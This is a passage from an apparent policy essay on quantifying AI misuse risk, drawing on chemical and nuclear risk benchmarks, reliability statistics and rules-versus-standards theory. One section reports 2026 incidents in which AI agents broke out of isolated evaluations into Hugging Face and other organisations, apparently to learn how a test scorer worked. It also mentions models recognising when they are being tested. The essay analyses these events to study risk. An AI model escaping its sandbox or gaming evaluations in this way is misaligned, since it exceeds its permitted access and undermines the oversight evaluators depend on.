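Given this uncertainty, a company might reasonably set a capability threshold without estimating the risk, but the threshold would still depend on assumptions about attackers and damage. Suppose the hypothetical developer will tolerate $600 million of extra damage a year. With six groups using the model and $5 billion at stake in each attack, that corresponds to an uplift of 2 percentage points, and the developer could set its threshold at a hacking score that represents this uplift. If the number of groups later doubled, a model just under the threshold would add about $1.2 billion of damage a year.

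A written chain makes that dependence visible and lets a checker account for safeguards, which a capability score usually doesn't reflect. If better account checks cut the share of groups using the model from 30% to 10%, the developer's $300 million estimate would fall to $100 million, though the model would be just as capable. Murray and colleagues make a similar argument against relying on thresholds alone, and add that publishing specific numbers lets experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". Their pilot supports this, because they traced a gap of more than 30 percentage points to one question about hacking contests.

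Most companies have not taken the first step, which is to state how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave all twelve companies it assessed scores below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, often because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. A company that publishes no tolerance still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily tell what that level is or notice if it rises. Researchers outside the companies built all the numerical models described here, without access to the developers' own records of misuse.

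The main objection is that a number like $300 million looks more certain than it is. Publishing the range helps, and sometimes settles the matter. If the developer tolerated $10 billion a year, its estimate would pass even at the top of the half-correlated range, though barely, and would fail only if nearly all the errors were in the same direction. If it tolerated $600 million, the limit would fall inside even the narrowest range, so the estimate couldn't show whether the model's risk was above or below that limit. A checker could then still compare the four inputs with the evidence, but the company or the regulator would have to decide how much doubt to accept.

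## What happened when several teams estimated the same industrial risk

Anyone deciding how much doubt to accept about an estimate like the invented developer's $300 million would want to know how far apart competent teams usually end up when they estimate the same risk. European safety engineers started measuring this spread in the 1980s by having several teams assess the same reactor or chemical plant and comparing their answers.

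### Trees and benchmark exercises

Industrial risk estimates usually rest on two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose an ammonia tank overflows only if its level gauge and its alarm both fail. If, to use made-up figures, the gauge fails once in ten years and the alarm is out of order 1% of the time, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. An event tree starts with a failure and works forwards through what might happen next. If, again with made-up figures, a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, the shut-off valve sticks one time in 100, and the wind blows towards the town a quarter of the time, gas reaches the town about once in 4 million years.

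These multiplications are valid only if the failures are independent. If a single power cut would disable both the gauge and the alarm, the tank will overflow much more often than once in 1,000 years. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A full probabilistic risk assessment combines many such trees with models of the consequences, such as how far a gas cloud spreads and what dose kills.

In a benchmark exercise, the organisers pick one plant and give every team the same documents and the answers to any team's questions. Each team estimates the risk with its own methods, and the organisers compare the results. They often add rounds in which all the teams must share some assumptions, to find out where the differences came from. The exercise shows how much a risk estimate depends on who produces it, but not which team is right. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*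 (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) points out that the organisers of the chemical exercises never compared the results with real data.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Between 1988 and 1990 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, had 11 teams assess an ammonia plant. The results differed greatly, but the organisers couldn't trace the reasons in enough detail, according to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000). The ASSURANCE project, which ran from May 1998 to April 2001, was a second attempt. Its final report is *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002).

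Seven experienced teams took part, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the research institutes TNO in the Netherlands and INERIS in France. The plant received ammonia by ship, truck and pipeline and stored it in a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes and ten pressurised tanks of up to 100 tonnes each. The teams visited the site once and then sent in questions. To keep the plant anonymous, the organisers invented its surroundings, including a dense population nearby.

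Six of the teams calculated accident frequencies. Their estimates for the rupture of one 10-inch pipe ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or from once in 50 million years to once in 2,500 years. The organisers then asked the teams to recalculate using the same assumptions about factors such as pipe length and hours of use per year.

| Event | First estimates (per year) | Highest ÷ lowest | With common assumptions | Highest ÷ lowest |
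|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,800 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 44 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads ships | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.0 × 10⁻³ | 615 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads trucks | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 |
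| Rupture of a truck's tank | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |

Most of the original 20,000-fold gap on the 10-inch pipe therefore came from different assumptions about the pipe. The team with the lowest figure assumed 100 metres of pipe, a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per metre per year, and only 20 hours of use a year, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Other teams assumed that the pipe ran all year. The team with the highest figure counted only 10 metres of pipe but included external damage, which made up most of its total.

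Using common assumptions didn't always bring the teams' estimates closer together. The estimates for the truck unloading arm stayed about as uncertain as before, because one team had split the arm's failure into four events and could find published data for only one, so its guesses for the other three dominated the result. For the truck's tank, the gap between estimates grew twentyfold, because one team's recalculated figure was more than 600 times its original one. The teams also took failure rates from different databases, and some took different numbers from the same database because they disagreed about which entry applied. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute most of these differences to analysts' choices and constraints, which they distinguish from gaps in scientific knowledge.

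### Leaving out the frequencies

Some European countries don't use accident frequencies when they decide what people may build near a chemical plant. They consider only how far the harm would reach if a particular accident happened. That distance looks easier to agree on than a frequency, and the approach resembles a capability threshold because both leave out how often anyone will cause a disaster.

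The ASSURANCE teams disagreed about how far a lethal concentration of ammonia would spread. For the rupture of one pressurised tank, in the same weather and with the same definition of a lethal concentration, one team estimated 570 metres and another 3,800 metres. For a ship's tank rupturing on the river, the estimates ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. The teams' assumptions about how much of the spilled ammonia would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%, and the science of such spills was unsettled.

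Definitions caused much of the trouble, as they did in the malware pilot. When the teams calculated the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some assumed that the whole contents would escape at once, others that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one that a hole would cover 40% of the roof. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the scenario definition as the most important source of uncertainty in the exercise.

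Adding the frequencies back did not always make the disagreement worse. Five teams produced comparable maps of the area where a permanent resident would face at least a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death from the plant. The average radius of that area ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, a twofold difference. For a yearly chance of at least one in 100,000, it ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres, about a tenfold difference. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two approaches can matter less than the choice of team.

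The teams' results again varied widely when they combined frequencies, consequences and population. For accidents with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most pessimistic team. That team had also given the highest frequencies for the 10-inch pipe and both unloading arms, and the longest lethal zone for the pressurised tank. A cautious team may therefore be cautious at every step of the estimate, in which case its errors would not cancel out.

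Even so, every team that calculated this figure found that the risk exceeded the Dutch criterion. The criterion tolerated about 10 people affected at that frequency, and even the lowest estimate was twice that. The teams agreed partly because the organisers had deliberately made the invented population dense. If the limit had been 100 people, the teams would have disagreed.

### What the teams agreed on

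The six teams that calculated frequencies mostly agreed on which accidents were more likely. They all put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely, and four of the six ranked the failure of the ship unloading arm as the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues slightly overstate the agreement on the least likely events when they call it complete, because the team with the lowest frequency for the 10-inch pipe gave the truck's tank a frequency about six times higher.

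The seventh team counted how many independent barriers would have to fail before each accident could happen, instead of calculating frequencies. Its ranking was nearly the reverse of the other teams' rankings. It placed the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship unloading arm among the least likely. Counting barriers ignores how strong each one is. A checker who counts an AI developer's safeguards without testing them could make the same mistake.

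A shared ranking helps an inspector decide what to look at first, but it can't show whether a plant's risk is above or below a numerical limit. All six estimates could be a hundred times too low and the order would be the same.

### The nuclear series and the error ranges

The Joint Research Centre also ran benchmarks for nuclear plants. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four of them, on the reliability of safety systems, common-cause failures, human error and event sequences. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes the event-sequence exercise as an extension of the other three, since a sequence that leads to reactor damage can involve equipment, the links between systems and the operators.

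Lauridsen and colleagues report that in an early exercise on systems reliability, each team's error range was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. An error range covers the uncertainty the team has thought of, given its own choices about data and structure, but not the possibility that another competent team would have chosen differently. If the same holds for AI, a regulator who takes one developer's threefold range at face value is probably underestimating the uncertainty.

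The human-error exercise is documented in the most detail. Poucet (1988), in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*, reports that fifteen teams from eleven countries took part. They estimated how often staff would make mistakes in routine tests, and how likely operators were to diagnose a fault correctly during an emergency. Boring and colleagues describe how the organisers narrowed the first task over three rounds. In the first round, the teams divided the work into such different subtasks that nobody could compare the results. The organisers then specified two errors to analyse and a common set of assumptions, but the estimates still varied widely. Finally, they specified one error and every step of the analysis except the calculation. The estimates moved closer together but still differed considerably.

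Teams using the same handbook still looked up their values in different tables, and those using the same table often chose different rows, even though most of the reasons for disagreement should have disappeared by then. The two main methods agreed fairly well with each other, but a checker should be suspicious of that agreement because some teams had used one method to calibrate the other.

### Predictions compared with real crews

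Researchers can put operators in a simulator and watch them fail, which they can't do with tank ruptures. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), reports the largest test of this kind. HRA stands for human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make a given mistake. Fourteen licensed crews worked through simulated emergencies at the Halden reactor project in Norway, without knowing which emergencies to expect. Thirteen teams of analysts, who had not seen the results, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each required action.

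One emergency was a burst tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water leak out of the reactor's cooling system. In the simple version, all 14 crews found and isolated the damaged generator in time. When the organisers also disabled some radiation indicators, seven of the 14 failed to do so in time. For a typical action in this emergency, the analysts' predicted probabilities of failure differed by a factor of about 100, even excluding the highest and lowest. In the other emergency, a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, the factor was about 10.

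Several teams were too optimistic about the hardest actions. Some correctly described the difficulties the crews would face but didn't raise their risk estimates to match, so an auditor persuaded by the written reasoning could still have accepted a poor estimate. No method was consistently high or low. Forester, Dang and colleagues, in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, found that one method with a reputation for caution sometimes gave optimistic figures. This matters to regulators who use a supposedly cautious method to screen out minor risks.

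The simulator results were also open to dispute. In the hard version of the water-supply emergency, three of ten crews started emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry. Two did so after their own mishandling had raised the reactor's pressure, which triggered a different instruction to start cooling. The organisers counted both as successes because they met the definition of success. With only 10 or 14 crews, the observed failure rates are also rough estimates, especially for actions that every crew completed.

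Almost every team at Halden used a different method, so the organisers couldn't easily separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. A follow-up in the United States, reported in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014), did so by having two teams use each of four methods. Its nine teams predicted how four crews would perform. Teams using the same method mostly came within a factor of 10 of each other, and most got the order of difficulty right. But many underestimated the difficulty of the hardest action, which all four crews failed. Four failures out of four are compatible with any true failure rate above about one half, so the comparison can show that a prediction was far too optimistic but little else.

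Liao and colleagues traced much of the remaining difference to decisions that the methods left to the analysts, such as how finely to divide a task and when to assume that someone would notice a mistake. More detailed analysis improved the analysts' understanding of events but not necessarily their numerical estimates. The US teams may have done better than those at Halden because they visited the plant, knew how American crews work, or had learned from the first study. The last explanation has some support, because after one team at Halden saw how its predictions for the burst tube had turned out, its predictions for the other emergency were very close to the results.

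An accurate estimate of the overall error rate doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking of which conditions are hardest. Boring and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Zimolong in which 48 people ran a simulated factory under 12 different conditions. They made errors 2.9% of the time. One standard method predicted 3.7%, and another predicted between 1.6% and 2.4%. But when judges ranked the 12 conditions by difficulty, their ranking correlated only weakly with the results (0.38). The judges weren't experts, which may partly explain the weak correlation.

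### Inspectors, hydrogen stations and a counterexample

Regulators rarely have time to build their own risk assessments and are more likely to review ones that companies submit. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes BEQUAR, an exercise based on this situation. National authorities, mostly from central and eastern Europe, reviewed the same risk analysis of a Hungarian plant that handled sulphur dioxide and ethanol. They could challenge its accident scenarios, frequencies and consequences. The organisers ran the revised inputs through one software package to see how much the reviews changed the estimated risk to the surrounding area. Because the software was the same, any difference had to come from the reviewers' judgments about the inputs.

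Hydrogen was a newer technology that analysts had less experience with, so it is a somewhat closer comparison with AI. Ham, Marangon and colleagues, in *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, describe how nine organisations assessed an imaginary hydrogen filling station surrounded by apartments, shops and a school. Two groups summarised their results in a risk matrix, a grid coloured according to likelihood and severity. One group put more than 20 scenarios in the red zone. The other put every scenario in the green zone, which meant that the station needed no further safety measures. The groups had divided the axes of the grid differently, so part of the disagreement was about what the colours meant.

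The participants' estimates of the probability that escaping hydrogen would not ignite also ranged widely, from zero to 85%. Two of them cited the same project document, but one gave zero and the other, which had also used a second source, gave 76%. The methods and results varied so much that the organisers added a second stage, in which everyone calculated the consequences of the same few leaks.

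Disagreement about methods doesn't always matter. In an exercise called RISMET, the Joint Research Centre and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency compared methods for deciding which pipes in a nuclear plant to inspect, and found that the differences between them had little effect on the plant's overall risk. Inspection affects only one contribution to that risk, so two very different inspection plans can leave the total almost unchanged. A checker should therefore find out whether resolving a disagreement would change the decision before spending months on it.

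### What carries over to AI

No published exercise appears to have given several independent teams the same file on an AI model and asked each of them to estimate the risk. The malware pilot came closest, since two groups of experts answered the same questions, but it covered only one step of one kind of attack. The reviewers of Righetti's epidemic model commented on a finished analysis, which is more like BEQUAR. OpenAI's four outside assessors won't provide comparable estimates, because each has a different assignment.

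The industrial results suggest that teams estimating the same AI risk would probably differ first about what counts as the event, as the industrial teams did about a "catastrophic rupture". The file given to the teams would have to specify what a successful attack is, which version of the model the attackers use and which safeguards are switched on. Even then, two teams could take different numbers from the same uplift trial, one using the result for all the participants and the other the result for those who attended nearly every session.

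The disagreement between consequence-only calculations applies only partly to AI evaluations. The estimates of 570 and 3,800 metres came from models of a gas cloud, and nobody was going to rupture the tank to test them, whereas a second team can rerun a capability evaluation. But the same problem arises when someone has to judge what a score means for harm, and ASSURANCE gives no reason to expect several teams to put a capability threshold in the same place.

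AI risk is harder to estimate than the risk from the ammonia store. The store was a fixed object with drawings, while a developer may update its model several times during an assessment. The ASSURANCE teams also had published failure rates for pipes, tanks and valves, and they still disagreed. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted catastrophes. Some data exists on ransomware and fraud, which is one reason to start with those risks.

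The biggest difference between industrial accidents and AI misuse is that misuse involves attackers who can adapt. Publishing a pipe's failure rate does not make it corrode faster, but a criminal who learns that one route is well guarded can try another or switch to a different company's model. So the probabilities in an event tree depend on the safeguards and on what attackers know about them. Teams would have to agree on how attackers respond, as well as on how often each step succeeds.

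All this could make AI teams' estimates differ more than those in any of the chemical exercises. But shared sources could also make the AI teams' estimates misleadingly close, as calibration did for the two human-error methods.

The Halden approach may transfer better than the chemical one, because researchers can test how people perform with AI and compare the results with predictions. The forecasts of the novice biology trial were a step in this direction, and the forecasters also overestimated how well the novices would do. In a misuse estimate, this error makes the AI model look more dangerous than it is, whereas overestimating the operators of a nuclear plant makes the plant look safer than it is.

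A first AI exercise could follow the ASSURANCE design. Each team would estimate the extra damage from one kind of cyberattack using the same evaluation results, transcripts and misuse records. The teams would then repeat the exercise with definitions fixed by the organisers, and finally calculate one link in the causal chain from identical inputs. This would show which disagreements a regulator could remove by prescribing the method.

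Having several teams estimate the same risk would also replace a guess about the uncertainty with a measurement. If the teams' estimates for the invented developer were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a tenfold range centred on $300 million, they would run from about $95 million to $950 million. A limit of $600 million would fall inside that range, so whether the developer passed could depend on which team it hired. But ASSURANCE took three years, and a developer would probably replace its model well before an exercise that long finished, so the organisers would learn more about the methods than about the original model.

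## Checking a risk estimate against later events

When several teams' estimates of the same risk range from $95 million to $950 million, the spread shows how much the teams disagree, but all the estimates could be wrong. Checkers can find out only by comparing them with later events. They can do this fairly quickly for common harms, but for the rare disasters that most safety triggers concern, they would have to wait far longer than any model stays in use.

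### What a clean record proves

If an event has the same probability *p* every year, the chance of getting through *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A checker can look for the highest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record, and rule out anything higher with 95% confidence. The answer is close to

*p* = 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided *n* is above 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death has shown only that the risk is probably below 1 in 100.

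It would take about 30,000 years without a mass-casualty attack to show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance of one is no higher than the hypothetical developer's figure of 0.01%. Ten years without an attack would rule out only yearly risks above about 26%.

A disaster would be much more informative than its absence. A checker who starts out thinking the developer's 0.01% and a rival's 1% are equally likely to be right should be about 52% confident in the developer's figure after ten years without an attack. If the attack came in the first year, the checker should be 99% confident in the rival's figure, but by then the trigger would have failed.

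The developer's hacking estimate, which assumed 0.06 extra successful attacks a year, is easier to test. If the true rate were ten times higher, there would be an 80% chance of two or more such attacks within five years, compared with less than 4% if the estimate were correct. However, someone would have to work out which attacks succeeded only because of the model, and criminals have no reason to reveal that.

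### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers debated this problem decades ago. Critical equipment on civil aircraft is required to have a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That is the chance for a single critical system, and each aircraft has many.

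That same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and a single failure is too little evidence for a precise estimate of the failure rate.

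Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment in which a program failed less often as testers removed its bugs. To reach the target failure rate, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by considering what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion and watches a system run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours. An observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to give even odds of a billion more, unless they already had good reason to trust the system.

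A developer's past successes are some evidence that its method will work again. If the method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which is about 92% after ten successes. An AI company's record of ten releases without a disaster is weaker evidence than this, because a release can exceed its risk limit without causing a disaster.

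Looking back on their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought its basic message still held, although faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Such tests leave doubt about whether the test harness and the means of deciding which answers are correct can be trusted. AI evaluators who run a model thousands of times face the same doubt, and their model may also recognise that it is being tested. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate, since that depends on the system and the evidence. In 1993 they had advised accepting a less demanding requirement where necessary and defending it openly as a political decision about acceptable risk.

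If a regulator has only an average risk estimate, treating it as the true risk gives a pessimistic forecast of the chance of avoiding any failure, as Strigini and Wright (2014) prove in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*. For example, if the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the average of 1% implies a 37% chance of a century without a disaster, but the actual chance is 57%. The proof covers systems with a single constant failure rate, and the result may not hold when several uncertain parts combine, as they do in most AI risk models.

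### Counting reactor accidents

Nuclear power has a long enough record to compare risk estimates with actual accidents. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had accumulated 15,247 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Probabilistic risk assessments for three newer designs predicted core damage (serious damage to the nuclear fuel) once every 1.4 million to 10 million reactor-years. Even the higher of those rates implies only about 0.01 accidents over that operating time, whereas Raju (2014) counted eight in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*.

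Other people have counted differently:

| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage at any reactor that ever supplied the grid, including experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |
| Significant melting of fuel at commercial reactors | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 |
| Accidents with the highest international severity rating | 4 | 14,500 | 3,600 |
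| Boiling-water reactors with two older types of containment, including Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 630 |
| US light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 3,840 |

The choice of rule changes the rate about sixfold, far too little to make predictions of one accident in a million years plausible. Raju rejects those predictions with near certainty under either way of counting Fukushima. He also allows for safety improving over time. But he compares predictions for new designs with accidents at older reactors, so the accident record can't show how safe the new designs are. The record is a better test of General Electric's 1966 claim that its reactors had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophic failure, since the reactors that melted at Fukushima were General Electric designs. The company had reached that figure by multiplying the failure rates of three subsystems, each supposed to fail once in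 100 years, as if they were independent.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), who are on the US regulator's staff, object that this use of the statistics treats reactors as interchangeable, despite differences in design, location and operation, and ignores improvements made after earlier accidents. They note that estimates for American boiling-water reactors alone differ about twentyfold. The objection is reasonable, but the twentyfold difference comes from the kind of model that the accident record is supposed to test. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the statistics and the models should prompt modelers to re-examine their methods.

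For the existing American plants, the gap is smaller. In recent models, core damage occurs on average once in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in the 3,840 reactor-years of the US record was about 17%, and there was one, at Three Mile Island in 1979. So the record is compatible with the models, but also with much higher or lower risks. Siu and colleagues calculate a 90% range from once in 100,000 reactor-years to once in 1,250.

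### Learning from near misses

Accidents are rare, but failures that could have led to one are more common. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied these accident precursors since 1979. Its analysts start from what went wrong, such as a pump that failed during a power cut, and calculate the probability that the event would have damaged the core. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, they use this figure to rank events. Hunter (2025) reports in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* that they received 165 event reports in 2024, screened out 141 and analysed the other 24 as potential precursors.

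Precursors let checkers test parts of an estimate without waiting for an accident. If a model assumes that a pump fails once in 1,000 starts but plants report one failure in 100, the checkers have found an error. NRC uses the programme to improve its own plant models. Studies of component failures have generally agreed with the figures in those models, but this is weak support because analysts take the figures from operating experience.

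An overall risk estimate can be wrong even if the failure rate for each component is right, because one event can cause many failures. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju points out that if each had a 10% yearly chance of failing independently, 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. A near miss can expose this kind of error when it follows a path to disaster that the model left out. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, analysts developed detailed fire models, which earlier assessments had largely lacked. Until analysts add the missing path to the model, they will also leave it out when they calculate how close a near miss came to disaster.

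### The 2026 incidents as AI precursors

Several events involving AI companies in 2026 would qualify as precursors. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

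METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, though they were supposed to be working in isolation. It judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than steal the answers.

After these findings, a developer's risk model can no longer assume that test environments are sealed unless the developer shows what has changed. It also can't assume that agents misbehave independently. If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined. A model that multiplies small probabilities for separate agents repeats General Electric's mistake. The timing also matters for models that assume quick detection, because OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

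METR's conclusion about what the agents were trying to do is less certain, because the investigators' visit was short and they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. If the conclusion is right, it supports a risk model in which agents cause damage while pursuing a good test result. It doesn't show what the same agents would do for a criminal, so it is little help in estimating uplift or how many criminals would use them.

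An inquiry into one incident can't establish a rate either. One break-in per 100 comparable test runs would be a much greater risk than one per 100,000, so the developer would have to disclose how many runs ended without a break-in. The nuclear analysts can also use a plant model to estimate how far an event was from disaster. The numerical AI models that SaferAI and Righetti built start with human attackers, so they have no branch for an agent that breaks out of its own test. Someone would have to add one, list the barriers that were still in place in July, and estimate how likely each was to fail. An auditor could reasonably ask for this after every such incident.

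### Scoring forecasts that resolve soon

Checkers can also test the people who make the estimates by asking them to forecast events whose outcomes will be known within a year or two. They can score the forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.25 if they report 90%.

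The Forecasting Research Institute has compared its expert panel's predictions about AI with what happened, and reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the novice biology trial, by contrast, forecasters overestimated how many people would succeed with AI help. An auditor therefore can't correct expert estimates by moving them all in the same direction. Experts may underestimate what a model can do and overestimate what a novice can do with it, and in a misuse estimate those errors would partly cancel out.

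A good score on such questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate the risk of very rare events. If two forecasters put the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.01% and 1%, their total Brier scores on that question would differ by only 0.001 after ten years without one. Pooling unrelated questions helps with moderately small probabilities, since a few hundred forecasts of 1% are enough for a rough check, but checking forecasts of 0.01% would take tens of thousands. Forecasters who predict next year's benchmark scores well may also have learned to extend trends, which wouldn't help them foresee an unprecedented path to disaster.

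Poor short-range forecasts are more informative. If a developer's risk model depends on how many of its accounts criminals use, how soon it detects them, or its next model's test scores, an auditor can ask the developer to record its predictions in advance and then check them a year later. If those predictions are repeatedly wrong, there is little reason to trust the developer's estimate of catastrophe risk.

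If later data gave the exact values of two of the four factors in the invented hacking model, its range under independent errors would shrink from between $33 million and $2.7 billion to between $63 million and $1.4 billion. The developer's $600 million limit would still fall inside that range, so we still wouldn't know whether the risk was above or below the limit.

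## Choosing between a precise rule and a general standard

Someone has to write the safety trigger even when the evidence can't show whether a risk is above or below a limit. Lawmakers can fix its content in advance, for example as a test score, or use a general phrase such as "unreasonable risk" and let someone decide later which models it covers. Legal scholars call the first a rule and the second a standard, which is different from a technical standard for products.

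A motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. The limit is over-inclusive because it prohibits some drivers from going at a safe speed, such as a careful driver doing 75 on an empty, dry road. It is also under-inclusive because it allows some drivers to go dangerously fast, such as one doing 65 in thick fog. A court applying the standard could acquit the careful driver and convict the one in the fog. But drivers would have a vaguer idea of what the law allows, and two courts might disagree about whether 75 was reasonable.

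The 60% trigger in the invented hacking case has both faults. It would catch a model that had memorised the answers, or one that only a few vetted engineers can use. It would miss a model that scores 50% because its testers gave it poor tools, or one that excels at a kind of attack the test leaves out.

### Three ways to retire a pilot

Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) compares three ways of writing the same policy. His imaginary regulator wants airline pilots to retire when the harm from the accidents they might cause outweighs the cost of finding and training replacements. The AI versions in this table are adapted from his.

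| Wording for pilots | Equivalent trigger for an AI model | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flying after the sixtieth birthday | The model solves 60% of the hacking tasks | Everyone reads it the same way | Grounds many safe pilots and may miss some unsafe ones |
| No flying if the pilot poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | The model poses an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe | Simple, and close to what the regulator wants | People interpret it in very different ways |
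| No flying if the pilot's age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and so on match a disqualifying entry in a set of tables | The model's scores, safeguards and number of users match a disqualifying entry | Objective, and may separate high risks from low ones | Hard to apply |

Diver calls a rule transparent if its words have well-defined and widely accepted meanings, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the behavior the regulator wanted. Improving one quality often worsens another. If the regulator lets especially fit 60-year-old pilots keep flying, it has to define "especially fit", and every definition is vague, arbitrary or complicated. An exemption for AI models with "strong safeguards" would create the same problem.

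A rule's wording alone doesn't show how precise it is. Diver points out that if everyone in aviation took "unreasonable risk" to mean "over 60", the two phrases would be equally transparent. He suggests an experiment in which people apply a rule to hypothetical cases. Their agreement with each other would measure transparency, their agreement with the regulator's intended answers would measure congruence, and the time they spent would measure accessibility.

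He thought such measures were expensive and imperfect. The expense might be worthwhile for an AI trigger that will govern a few very large decisions. A regulator could give several auditors the same dozen files on real or invented models and ask whether each model meets the draft trigger. If the auditors disagreed about four of the twelve, the regulator would learn of the problem before a company's lawyers did.

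Transparent rules also protect equal treatment, because they define in advance which cases are alike and give officials less room to favor anyone. This matters when a regulator oversees a few rich and well-connected companies. But such rules also stop officials from making sensible exceptions. An official bound by the 60% trigger must apply it to a model that scored 61%, even if everyone involved thinks the model is harmless.

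### What it costs to decide in advance

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as a question of when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, the lawmaker does so before anyone acts, and with a standard, a court or regulator does so afterwards, each time a case comes up.

Suppose a rule costs 10 units to write and 1 to apply to each case, while a standard costs 2 to write and 3 per case. With these invented figures, both cost 14 for four cases. For one case the standard is cheaper (5 against 11), but for a hundred cases the rule is (110 against 302). This is a good reason to have numerical speed limits, since courts and police deal with huge numbers of drivers. Kaplow adds that people can find out what a rule requires at lower cost, so they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content a court supplies later.

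A regulator of frontier AI would have few cases to decide. If four developers each made two major releases a year, it would have eight decisions to make. A precise rule that never went out of date would make up for the effort of writing it within about six months. But AI tests can go out of date faster than that. OpenAI, for example, recommended SWE-bench Pro only from February to July 2026. A rule that named the benchmark in February would have covered three or four of the eight decisions before it needed replacing.

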